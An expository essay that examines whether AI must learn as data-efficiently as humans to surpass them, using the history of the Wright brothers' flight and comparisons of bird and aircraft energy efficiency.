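# The birds-and-planes analogy: must artificial intelligence learn as efficiently as people to surpass them?

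## The argument and the gap in learning it tries to explain away

The birds-and-planes analogy uses the history of flight to answer a criticism of artificial intelligence (AI). Today's AI systems need far more examples than a person does to learn a comparable skill, and critics take this as a sign that the systems lack something essential to intelligence. Writers who use the analogy reply that an engineer in 1890 could have watched an albatross and drawn a similarly pessimistic conclusion about flying machines. Aeroplanes now outdo every bird in speed, range and payload, although they do not flap and they use more energy than the best avian fliers to move a kilogram a given distance.

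Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Aircraft exceed birds at tasks people value, such as carrying passengers and freight quickly over long distances.
2. They do so by other means than birds use, and at a higher cost in energy.
3. A plentiful resource, engine power fed by fuel, made up the difference.
4. Computing power and data may do the same for AI.
5. So inefficient learning need not keep a machine from becoming better than people at the things people want done.

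The history is fairly secure, and most of the disagreement is about extending the argument from engines to computers. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) notes that engineers took inspiration from birds and then built fixed-wing craft on aerodynamic principles. Banerjee sees the same separation of function from biological form in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Banerjee also warns that the comparison may mislead, because physicists understand the laws that constrain flight, while intelligence depends on goals, values and contexts. The warning has some force, since an aeronautical engineer can calculate what a stronger engine will do for a given wing, but nobody has a comparable equation for predicting skill at running a company from computing power.

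### Possibility and forecast

People draw either a weak or a strong conclusion from the analogy, and often switch between the two. The weak one, the possibility claim, is that a machine's lack of some feature of the brain does not show that it cannot exceed human competence. The strong one, the forecasting claim, is that capable machines will arrive soon after a key resource passes the level found in nature.

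Flight bears on the possibility claim as a counterexample. Anyone who argues that machines will fail at something because they lack the trait animals use to do it is relying on a general rule, and aeroplanes are a clear exception to that rule. A sceptic can still argue that learning from few examples is indispensable for some particular task, perhaps because the world offers few examples of it. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo places the burden of proof on the sceptic. A bird as wasteful as a plane would soon die, yet planes work fine, so the sceptic has to show both that the missing trait is necessary and that engineers will not acquire it soon. The most direct evidence would come from AI itself. If a data-hungry system beats skilled people at a task, that shows, without any analogy to birds, that surpassing people at that task doesn't require learning as efficiently as they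 do.

The forecasting claim needs much more. Forecasters have to choose the key variable, the quantity that decides when a technology becomes feasible, before anyone knows the outcome, and they have to measure nature's level of it. They also need a record of many inventions, including failures, to judge how often and how quickly machines follow once engineers pass that level. A single success, remembered because it succeeded, can't establish that rate. Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent for forecasting but calls it weak evidence and asks for a more thorough study of inventions with a counterpart in nature.

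So one can accept the possibility claim and think the forecast worthless. A missed forecast, equally, would leave the possibility claim where it was.

### Competence, sample efficiency and energy

Competence is how well a system performs a task after training, however much training it needed. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. If one chess player reaches master strength after a thousand games and another reaches the same strength after a million, they are equally competent, but the first is a thousand times more sample-efficient.

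Energy is a separate matter, and models use it both in training and every time somebody runs them. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a live conversation with a system such as ChatGPT uses at least 100 times as much power as a whole human brain. The energy used to run a model can fall without any improvement in learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models that can handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. At that length, the larger model needs only 27% of the computation per token that an earlier DeepSeek model needed. Computation is a rough proxy for energy, and the saving doesn't show how much text the new model had to learn from.

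The analogy therefore compares different kinds of cost. A plane's inefficiency adds to the airline's fuel bill on every flight, whereas a developer pays for a model's inefficient learning mainly during training.

### The gap in numbers

The comparison with people is easiest to quantify for language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, that learns by predicting text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but DeepSeek has reported that its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, learned from 33 trillion tokens before that further training.

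The usual figure for a child's language exposure comes from BabyLM, a research competition in which entrants train language models on amounts of text similar to what a person encounters. In *Bigger is not always better* (2025), several of its organisers, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, estimate that a child in the United States encounters under 100 million words by the onset of adolescence. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how a BabyLM model learns grammar, associates that total with an age of about 12.

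Tokens and words are different units, so the two figures need a conversion. A common rule of thumb is 0.75 words per token. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, tested the rule and found it too simple: for the tokenizer of DeepSeek's earlier models, the average over the 10,000 most frequent English words was closer to 0.6. That average gives rare words on the list the same weight as common ones, so it probably understates ordinary prose. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) uses 0.8 for large samples of English. Taking the lower value:

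33 trillion tokens × 0.6 words per token ≈ 20 trillion words

20 trillion words ÷ 100 million words ≈ 200,000

At 0.8 words per token, the ratio is about 260,000. Part of the training text is presumably computer code and mathematics, which are hard to measure in words. Other published figures give smaller ratios of the same order of magnitude. Meta's Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion, which its developers estimate is equivalent to more than 15 trillion of other models' tokens. At 0.75 words per token, 15 trillion tokens is a little over 110,000 childhoods of talk.

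The size of the gap depends more on which human is chosen than on which model. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between 100,000 and about a million words a month, with the low figure applying where adults talk to them little. For literate adults, Frank added an allowance for reading. Those bounds give the following multiples.

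| Learner | Words heard or read | 20 trillion words as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million | 3.3 million |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million | 330,000 |
| Child of about 12, BabyLM figure | 100 million | 200,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who does not read, low estimate | 30 million | 670,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 50,000 |

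The gap has widened over time because developers have trained models on more text, which does not mean that the models have become worse learners. Frank's 2023 comparison used GPT-3, which learned from 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, which learned from about a trillion, and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) described a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude, and sometimes as many as six.

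The ratio therefore measures total data consumed and tracks sample efficiency only loosely. A proper comparison would hold skill constant, but a twelve-year-old cannot answer the graduate-level science questions on which DeepSeek tests its models. BabyLM is a fairer test because it fixes the amount of data and measures skill. Wilcox and colleagues report that some of the best models trained on 100 million words or fewer fell only a few percentage points short of people at judging whether sentences are grammatical. The gap nearly closes on that one skill, though models may read the same text many times. The organisers now allow about ten passes, partly because entries that used more computation tended to do better.

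Models look much worse at other skills. Children can learn the rules of a new board game at school, but Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of text showed no comparable ability to learn a new task from a description or a few examples. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for entries for that year, still lists this ability, known as in-context learning, as hard to instil in models of BabyLM size.

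The size of the gap, as a multiple, also changes through childhood. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a statistical model to the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. The model assumes that the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If κ were 1, doubling a child's age, and so their accumulated experience, would double the odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by roughly 1,500. Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, and their κ stayed around 1.

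That result fits the scaling law for language models, L = E + B/D^β, where L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no amount of data can remove, and B and β are fitted constants. Under this law, each doubling of data removes the same fraction of the removable error, whereas the children's proportional return rose as they grew. The data are parents' reports of what their children say, and older children also have more mature brains, so κ reflects both better learning and growth. Still, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank's small models showed no such change during training.

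### What the senses and evolution add to the child's side

Counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. To close the gap entirely, sensory experience would have to provide as much information as about 20 trillion words by the age of 12. A child of that age has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so each waking second would have to provide the equivalent of 100,000 words. At six bytes a word, that is 600 kilobytes a second, close to the data rate of a high-definition video stream. Measured as raw data, eyesight alone could plausibly close the gap.

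Raw data is a generous measure of human experience, since one second in a kitchen looks much like the next. But *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) argues that repetitive experience still counts as training, because long exposure to the same observations is how a learner finds out what matters. This is reasonable as a point about learning in general, but the experiments on language give it only modest support. BabyLM has let entrants train on images paired with text, and Choshen and colleagues report that none of those entries beat the organisers' baselines. Frank had also suggested that conversation with adults might explain part of the gap, but entries that learned through interaction did no better than those in the main track. However, there were few entries of either kind, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for years of seeing and handling things.

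However, a more lifelike test suggests that a little grounded experience can teach some word meanings. Scientific American reported on a team that trained a basic model on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera worn on and off by one child between the ages of six and 25 months. The recordings covered around one per cent of the child's waking hours, and the model learned to match some nouns to the right images, though that is far from fluent speech. Nobody has measured the sensory correction. It could explain the whole gap if every byte counts, but the BabyLM results suggest that it explains much less of the gap in grammar and vocabulary. It is probably largest for skills such as handling objects, which text contains little about.

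The other standard correction is that children do not start from nothing. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum contrasts AI that starts "very dumb" with people, who are "intelligent from the start". According to Frank's 2023 article, this head start might be built-in knowledge of objects and agents, or constraints on the brain's architecture that make such knowledge quick to acquire. The Transmitter attributes it to 500 million years of evolution, whose results each animal inherits through a "genomic bottleneck", the limited set of instructions in its genes.

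The size of this correction depends on what one counts. One option is to count the information stored in the human genome, which has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. If all of it were text, it would come to about 125 million words, and adding those to the child's 100 million would cut the ratio from 200,000 to about 90,000. But a good rule for learning can reduce the data a learner needs by far more than the rule's own length, and evolution produced the genome by trial and error across an enormous number of lives. If one counts all of that experience as the child's, the gap disappears, and the language model may even be the more efficient learner.

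Which account is right makes little difference to the possibility claim. Either way, a developer has to make up for the lack of evolution's wiring, and it is an open question whether text and computing power are enough. But the choice of account does affect which kinds of learning should be compared. If pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, is the counterpart of evolution, then the counterpart of childhood is in-context learning, which can take only a handful of examples. Frank notes in a 2026 paper that this ability typically emerges only after training on vastly more data than children receive.

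## How the aeroplane was invented, and what it took from birds

The analogy rests on the premise that aeroplanes and birds fly by different means, which is roughly half true. The aeroplane that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in 1903 had curved wings, as birds do, and balanced in a way that birds also use. It also had propellers and a petrol engine, which have no counterpart in birds. The inventors' papers show how they came to keep some features of birds and drop others.

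### Why flapping is hard

A bird's wing produces both lift, which holds the bird up, and thrust, which drives it forward, while also keeping it balanced. Changing the stroke of a flapping wing to get more thrust also changes the lift and the balance, so it is very difficult to get one right before starting on the others.

People are also badly built for flying by flapping wings. In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809 and 1810), Cayley observed that a bird's breast muscles supply more than two-thirds of its muscular strength. The muscles a man could use to flap wings probably make up less than a tenth of his body.

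An engine could solve that problem, but large flapping wings have another. A wing gives little support on the upstroke. Cayley explained that a small bird beats its wings so fast that it is still rising from one stroke when the next begins. A large wing moving at the same speed takes longer over each stroke, so the machine sinks before the next downstroke. The distance an unsupported body falls grows with the square of the time (½gt²), so it falls about a centimetre in a twentieth of a second but nearly five metres in a full second. A large wing also meets the air far from its hinge, so the engine has to work against a long lever.

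### Cayley divides the problem

George Cayley, an English baronet born in 1773, found a way around this. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley*, earlier experimenters assumed that one mechanism had to provide both lift and forward motion, as it does in birds, so they built flapping machines called ornithopters. In 1799 Cayley engraved a silver disc with a design that had a fixed wing for lift, a separate device for thrust and a tail for control.

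He still learned from birds, but mainly from birds that were not flapping. The rook was convenient because it has about one square foot of wing for each pound of weight, and Cayley found that it could skim on still wings at about 34.5 feet per second. From this he worked out what a machine would need. He imagined a surface of 200 square feet carrying 200 pounds at 35 feet per second, tilted six degrees to its path. The air pushes at right angles to the surface, so the backward part of the push equals the upward part multiplied by the tangent of six degrees, about 0.105:

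200 pounds × 0.105 ≈ 21 pounds

Pulling with 21 pounds of force at 35 feet per second takes about 1.3 horsepower. Cayley had left out the resistance of the pilot and frame, so the real figure would be higher. Still, with a fixed wing he could estimate how much power an engine would need to deliver.

Cayley had no such engine, but one of his gliders lifted a ten-year-old boy in 1849, and another carried his coachman about 900 feet across a valley in 1853. Although he had separated lift from thrust, he returned to birdlike flapping designs several times, according to the Commission's account, once because he couldn't find a workable means of propulsion.

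### Lilienthal's measurements

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied birds more closely than any earlier builder. He and his brother Gustav measured the force of air on artificial wings, mostly in 1874 and 1888, according to the Lilienthal Museum, and he published a book on the results in 1889. In its English edition, *Bird Flight as a Basis of Aviation* (Lilienthal, 1911), he advised builders to match the wings of large birds. The wing should curve from front to back, and the depth of the curve, or camber, should be about a twelfth of the wing's width, as in a bird.

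Air pushes on a flat plate at right angles to its surface, as in Cayley's calculation. On a cambered, or curved, plate, the push leans further forward, which gives more lift and less resistance. Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, credited Lilienthal with discovering this, although they disputed his figures.

The same chapter contains advice that proved fruitless. Lilienthal thought that a practical machine could do without a light, powerful motor. The pilot would get thrust by using his legs to beat the wing-tips, while the inner parts of the wings stayed still and carried the weight, much as they do in a large bird. Lilienthal had got both the camber and the beating tips from the same careful study of birds, and only later trials could show that the camber was the one worth keeping.

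Between 1891 and 1896 Lilienthal made his famous glider flights, balancing by swinging his body. He died on 10 August 1896 after a crash. Wilbur Wright (1900), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an engineer and historian of flying machines, blamed Lilienthal's failure on both his method and his equipment. Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, too little to learn any difficult skill. Wilbur also thought that birds had a more forceful way of regaining their balance than shifting their weight.

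### The Wrights and the problem of balance

The news of Lilienthal's death revived the Wrights' interest in flight. They ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and approached flying as something a person has to learn to do. In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur argued that builders already knew how to make wings that could lift a machine and engines that could drive it. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted off the ground in 1893 but crashed because its operators could not balance or steer it. Wilbur thought every other difficulty was minor compared with balance and steering.

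On balance, the Wright brothers did look to birds. In a letter of May 1899 (reprinted in *Information, Please*), Wilbur called birds the most perfectly trained gymnasts in the world and said people might never equal them. According to *An Inkling of an Idea*, he watched a pigeon make a series of turns too quickly to be shifting its weight, and concluded that it must be steering with its wings. In his 1900 letter to Chanute, he wrote that a buzzard tipped by a gust levels itself by twisting its wing-tips in opposite directions.

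The Wrights' version of this was wing warping, in which the pilot twists the whole wing structure so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle, gets more lift and rises. Orville first suggested mounting the wings on geared axles, but Wilbur judged this too heavy. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, by the historian Tom Crouch, dates the solution to about 20 July 1899, when Wilbur noticed that he could twist a small paper box he was handling without weakening it. Within weeks he had tested the idea on a kite. *The Wright Brothers* (Kelly, 1943) gives the kite's span as five feet and says the operator twisted it from the ground with four cords.

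It is harder to say whether birds gave the brothers the principle. Wilbur's letter is good evidence because he wrote it nine years before the brothers' patent lawsuits gave anyone a motive to distort the story. But he had already flown the kite by then, so the letter can't show which came first. Orville later said that he could think of nothing original they had learned from birds. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) reports that he compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, whose moves you notice only once you know the trick. Most likely, birds suggested the principle, or at least gave the brothers confidence in it, and the box supplied the mechanism.

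Watching birds also helped the Wrights judge other people's designs. Many builders set their wings in a shallow V, which tends to right the aircraft in calm air. Wilbur Wright (1900), in *Observations on Soaring*, noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a V, struggled more in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. The brothers rejected the V and arched their wings slightly the other way.

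### The wind tunnel and the flights of 1903

For their 1901 glider the Wrights used Lilienthal's camber of one in twelve, and they calculated its lift from the published figures. The method was to multiply a standard pressure coefficient by the square of the wind speed, the wing area, and Lilienthal's value for a curved wing at the chosen angle. For 308 square feet of wing at three degrees, in a wind of 17 miles per hour, the sum comes to:

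0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds, so it should just have flown. In practice the wind would not lift even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur suspected that their wind gauge read nearly 15% high, that the standard coefficient was at least 20% too large, and that Lilienthal's value was nearly 50% too large. Those corrections together bring the prediction down to about 100 pounds, and he thought that stacking one wing above the other cost a little more. (Later measurements put the coefficient near 0.0033, so Lilienthal was less at fault than Wilbur supposed.)

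The brothers stopped trusting other people's tables, so in the autumn and winter of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a box in which a fan blew air past small model wings. They tabulated results for nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees, or about 900 measurements in all. In a letter published by Shapell, a foundation that collects manuscripts, Orville credits this work with making their first powered machine possible.

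Gliding revealed a problem that flying the kite had not. When the pilot warped the wings, the side at the steeper angle also met more resistance and slowed down, so it could drop when it should have risen. A fixed vertical fin made this worse. The brothers fixed most of the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping. They made nearly 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902.

The Wright brothers expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found that the engineers had only rules of thumb. So they treated each blade as a wing travelling along a spiral, which let them use their own tables for wings. Wright and Wright reported that the propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third better than Hiram Maxim or Samuel Langley had managed. Langley's full-size machine failed twice in the weeks before the Wrights flew. The brothers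 built the engine themselves, with their mechanic Charles Taylor. It gave 12 horsepower once it had warmed up, which was enough to fly a machine that weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot.

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, they made four flights into a wind of more than 20 miles per hour.

| Flight | Pilot | Time in the air | Distance over the ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
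| 1 | Orville | 12 seconds | about 120 feet |
| 2 | Wilbur | under 13 seconds | about 195 feet |
| 3 | Orville | 15 seconds | just over 200 feet |
| 4 | Wilbur | 59 seconds | 852 feet |

A gust wrecked the machine soon after the last landing. Its successor sometimes rolled over sideways in a turn no matter what the pilot did, and the brothers did not fully fix this until late September 1905. According to Callander, they gave the pilot separate controls for wing warping and the rudder that year.

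### What they kept, dropped and added

| Feature | In birds? | In the Wrights' aeroplanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambered wing | Yes | Kept, but shallower than Lilienthal's: about one in 20 in 1903 |
| Wings at unequal angles for balance | Yes | Kept, as wing warping |
| Banking to turn | Yes | Kept |
| Flapping | Yes | Dropped |
| Feathers | Yes | Dropped in favour of cloth over a wooden frame |
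| Vertical rudder | No | Added |
| Propeller | No | Added, with blades designed as small wings |
| Petrol engine | No | Added |
| Wind tunnel | No | Added, as a research tool |

Nearly all the features the Wrights kept from birds are those of a gliding bird. They needed a new source of thrust to replace flapping, so they used an engine and a propeller. They designed even the propeller with the same tables they used for the wings.

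### Did progress begin when imitation stopped?

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the AI researchers Hayes and Ford say that flight advanced once engineers stopped trying to imitate nature and set themselves clear functional goals. They say the Wrights separated lift, power and the different kinds of control, and solved them one at a time with unnatural devices such as box kites and vertical fins. They add that engineers did not find the airfoil, the wing's cross-section, in nature, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. The Lilienthal Museum's *Otto Lilienthal* says almost the opposite, that Lilienthal's research on birds founded the science of wing aerodynamics and inspired the Wrights.

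The primary sources support the museum's account of the airfoil. In 1809 Cayley noticed that a rook's wing gave more support than experiments on flat plates predicted, and he suspected its hollow shape was the reason. Lilienthal took his one-in-twelve curve from birds and said so. Neither man had a complete theory of lift, but both had seen in birds what to test. Hayes and Ford also place Lilienthal's gliders around 1880, a decade too early.

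Hayes and Ford are more convincing about flapping. Cayley departed from birds by separating lift from thrust, and nobody flew under power with a pilot until builders had adopted that separation. Hayes and Ford are also right about method, because the Wrights got from a disappointing glider to a working aeroplane by measuring model wings, and watching buzzards could not have replaced those measurements. But "one at a time" is too simple. The brothers could not solve balance separately from steering, since warping the wings to correct balance upset the steering, and they were still working on the problem in 1905.

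Wilbur's own reason for thinking people could fly was more general than either account. He argued that insects, fishes, reptiles, birds and mammals all fly, though their bodies have very little in common, so it was reasonable to suppose that people might fly too. This is close to the possibility claim, and Wilbur made it as someone who studied birds carefully and copied them selectively. Although aeroplanes don't flap their wings, they are poor evidence that engineers can ignore birds.

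### When aircraft overtook birds

The Wrights described their first flight as "very modest compared with that of birds". It was modest in distance, but its speed was already respectable. The machine covered only about ten feet per second over the ground because it was flying into a strong wind. Its speed through the air was over 45 feet per second, faster than the 34.5 feet per second at which Cayley's rooks had skimmed. Aeroplanes took longer to beat the best birds, and how long depends on the measure.

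| Measure | Best known mark for a bird | Aeroplane that passed it | Year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payload | A few kilograms of prey, carried by a large eagle | Wright Flyer, carrying a pilot | 1903 |
| Speed in level flight | About 111 km/h, common swift | French racing monoplanes, up to 133 km/h | 1911 |
| Speed in a dive | About 390 km/h, peregrine falcon | US Navy Curtiss racer, 429 km/h in level flight | 1923 |
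| Altitude | About 11,300 m, a vulture that struck an airliner in 1973 | US Navy Wright Apache, about 11,700 m | 1927 |
| Distance without a stop | 13,560 km, bar-tailed godwit in 2022 | US Navy Lockheed Neptune, 18,083 km | 1946 |

Most of these dates were worked out in hindsight, because biologists recorded the best marks for birds long after the aeroplanes had flown. Some unrecorded bird may have gone higher or further. The table also compares each aeroplane with a record-holding species, which is a harsh standard. A customer would have cared about the mix of abilities, and aeroplanes surpassed birds on that early. By 1908 the Wrights had a contract with the US government for a machine that could carry two men and enough fuel for 125 miles, at 40 miles per hour.

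Aeroplanes could lift more than flying animals from the start. In a 1917 letter quoted in Wright Brothers History (2024), Orville Wright remarked that nature had never produced a large creature that could fly, and he put the biggest pterodactyl at around thirty pounds (14 kilograms). Fossils have since shown that he was wrong about pterodactyls. The largest may have weighed 200 kilograms or more, but the 1903 Flyer and its pilot weighed about 340.

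Birds still outdo aeroplanes in some ways. A common swift can stay in the air for ten months, feeding as it flies, which is far longer than any aeroplane has stayed up. Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on the branch of a tree. A small robot did perch on a branch in 2022, but it was an ornithopter, a machine that flies by flapping its wings.

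## Energy use: albatross, butterfly and Boeing 747

Birds can also beat aeroplanes on energy use. The analogy depends on this comparison because it treats the fuel a plane burns as the counterpart of the data an AI system learns from. Kokotajlo cites the figures in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020), which compares two animals with nine flying machines. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, wanted to know how engineers usually fare against evolution, as a guide to how artificial minds might compare with natural ones. *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019) outlines the wider project and lists 32 candidate problems, from swimming to liver function. One question was how the first machines to match evolution's performance compared in efficiency with evolution's best designs.

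The researchers chose their fliers informally. They began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, and were surprised that all three scored similarly on one of their measures. They then looked for machines that might use very little fuel. These included a paramotor (a paraglider with a propeller strapped to the pilot's back), a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on less than a gallon of fuel. They added several other planes for reasons they call "now obscure". They also wanted to include tiny drones but found no data.

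The comparison uses two measures, the distance a flier covers per unit of energy and transport efficiency, which is that distance multiplied by the flier's mass. Where an input was uncertain, such as a plane's weight during a flight, the low estimate uses the least favourable value and the high estimate uses the most favourable.

| Flier | Mass | Metres per kilojoule | Transport efficiency (kg·m/J) |
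| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.6 g | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 5.9–12.7 kg | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 2.7–5.0 kg | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | 274–338 kg | 0.08–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 184–397 tonnes | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

*Flights of wonder*, a short note announcing the end of the study, summarises the result as "Evolution mostly won." The best animal by transport efficiency, the albatross, beats the best machine, the 747, by a factor of about two to eight. The gap is much larger when measured by distance alone, with the butterfly beating the best machine, the model aeroplane, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

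AI Impacts calls all this weak evidence about what either engineers or evolution could achieve. The sample is small, and none of the fliers evolved or was designed purely to score well on these measures; an albatross, for example, also has to feed and breed. The butterfly's numbers are especially rough. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) had to use the metabolic rate of another species. Its high estimate also assumes that a monarch soars 85% of the time, which lets it cover four-fifths of the distance on less than a fifth of the energy.

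### The albatross and the 747 worked through

Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, starts from a resting bird, which uses about 1,833 kilojoules a day. Flying multiplies that by 2.35, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

1,833 kJ × 2.35 ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 0.050 kJ per second

The birds average 12 metres per second over the ground, so:

12 m/s ÷ 0.050 kJ/s = 240 m/kJ

240 m/kJ × 5.9 to 12.7 kg ≈ 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J

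For the plane, Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400*, uses a fuel consumption of 10.77 kilograms per kilometre on a medium-haul flight, at 44 megajoules per kilogram:

10.77 kg × 44 MJ/kg ≈ 474 MJ per kilometre, or 0.0021 m/kJ

0.0021 m/kJ × 183,523 to 396,893 kg ≈ 0.39 to 0.83 kg·m/J

Those two weights are the plane's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight, and the weight on any real flight falls between them. The albatross leads by a factor of 1.7 when the plane's best score is compared with the bird's worst, and by 7.7 when the plane's worst is compared with the bird's best.

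The albatross travels about 114,000 times as far per joule as the 747 (240 ÷ 0.0021). Nearly all of that gap comes from the plane's size. A 319-tonne 747 weighs as much as about 40,000 albatrosses of 8 kilograms each, and its transport efficiency is about 2.9 times worse. Multiplying these two factors gives roughly 114,000 again.

### How efficiency changes with size

A flier in level flight has to push itself forward against drag. The ratio of lift to drag tells you how hard: at a ratio of 20, the push is a twentieth of the flier's weight. David MacKay's *Planes II*, a chapter on the physics of flight from the book *Sustainable Energy – Without the Hot Air*, assumes that ratio and an engine that turns a third of the fuel's energy into useful work. Dividing by the strength of gravity gives the transport efficiency:

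(1/3 × 20) ÷ 9.8 ≈ 0.68 kg·m/J

The flier's mass does not appear in the formula. In this simple model, the energy needed per metre is proportional to weight, so a heavier flier travels less far per joule but has the same transport efficiency. This helps explain AI Impacts' observation that its eleven fliers span more than eight orders of magnitude in distance per joule but less than two in transport efficiency.

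Real fliers become somewhat more efficient as they get bigger. Hedenström (2010), in *Extreme Endurance Migration*, reports that the power birds use in cruising flight grows as mass^0.74. A bird ten times heavier therefore uses about 5.5 times the power, and at the same speed its transport efficiency would be about 1.8 times as high. *The fastest animals and vehicles are neither the biggest nor the fastest* gives a similar rule for helicopter engines, in which efficiency grows as the fourth root of size, so an engine ten times larger would also be about 1.8 times as efficient.

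The 747's size alone gives it an advantage over the albatross, so a fairer comparison would be with a machine of about the bird's own weight. The Spirit of Butts' Farm comes close, at just under 5 kilograms with a full tank, according to *Energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt's Farm* (Fernandez, 2020). The albatross goes about eight times as far per joule, and its transport efficiency is between 9 and 35 times as high.

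### How much of the albatross's lead is wind

Albatrosses draw energy from the wind over the ocean. AI Impacts did not count that energy, and leaving it out greatly raises the bird's score. MacKay gives an albatross a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and an early 747 a ratio of 18. In still air, a bird with a ratio of 20 could not exceed 20 ÷ 9.8, or about 2.0 kg·m/J, even if its muscles wasted no energy. An 8-kilogram albatross scores 1.9 in the study, and real muscles waste most of the energy in food, so the wind must supply much of the energy for its flight. If both fliers turned a third of their fuel energy into useful work in still air, the bird would score 0.68 and the plane 0.61.

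Wind-tunnel studies and data on small drones also suggest that birds' wings have no great advantage. Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, compared published results for gliding birds and drones weighing under 20 kilograms. They left out soaring because its benefits depend on the local wind and the bird's path. To their surprise, they found no definitive evidence that any gliding bird was more or less efficient than a comparable drone, although the measurements were too uncertain to rule out a modest difference.

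A bird that flaps all the way makes a cleaner comparison with an airliner. Hedenström describes bar-tailed godwits flying 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand in about eight days, or 57 kilometres an hour, while burning 0.42% of their body mass each hour. That was the lowest rate anyone had found for powered animal flight. Fat holds about 40 megajoules per kilogram, much like jet fuel, so each kilogram of godwit uses about 168 kilojoules an hour:

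57,000 m ÷ 168,000 J ≈ 0.34 kg·m/J

This is slightly below the study's low estimate for the 747. Kokotajlo's remark that a bird as wasteful as a plane would soon die is wrong about the 747 when energy use is compared per kilogram, because a bird with the same transport efficiency could cross the Pacific. The remark better describes the Wright Flyer, whose transport efficiency was 6 to 15 times worse than the godwit's.

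The albatross seems far more efficient than the plane partly because the comparison leaves out the energy it gets from the wind. Similarly, a child seems to learn far more efficiently than a language model partly because counting words leaves out what the child sees and what it inherits from evolution. For the albatross, though, the missing input can be estimated, and it accounts for most of the bird's advantage.

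### Which measure corresponds to data per skill?

The comparison with sample efficiency depends on whether skill is more like distance flown or like mass moved over a distance.

The case for transport efficiency is that a fair test of two learners holds skill constant. In flight, the equivalent is to hold the job constant and measure how much energy each flier needs to move one kilogram one kilometre. This is also close to what airline customers pay for. By AI Impacts' middle estimates, engineers raised transport efficiency about 15-fold between the Wright Flyer and the 747-400. Distance per joule fell about 60-fold over the same period, even though aeroplanes clearly improved.

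One can object that much of the mass a 747 moves is its own. Dabiri (2019) makes a related point about ships in *Landmarks and Frontiers in Biological Fluid Dynamics*. Their great mass lowers their energy use per kilogram, but this may be an artefact of the measure. MacKay estimates that cargo makes up about one-third of the mass of a full 747 freighter, and that the passenger version carries one person 25 kilometres per litre of fuel. If a litre of fuel holds 38 megajoules and a passenger weighs 75 kilograms, the albatross's lead grows as follows.

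| What counts as the load | Transport efficiency (kg·m/J) | Albatross's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 747, whole aircraft | 0.39–0.83 | 2 to 8 times |
| 747, cargo only | 0.23 | 6 to 13 times |
| 747, passengers only | 0.05 | 30 to 60 times |
| Wright Flyer, whole aircraft | 0.022–0.061 | 20 to 140 times |
| Wright Flyer, pilot only | 0.005–0.012 | 120 to 600 times |

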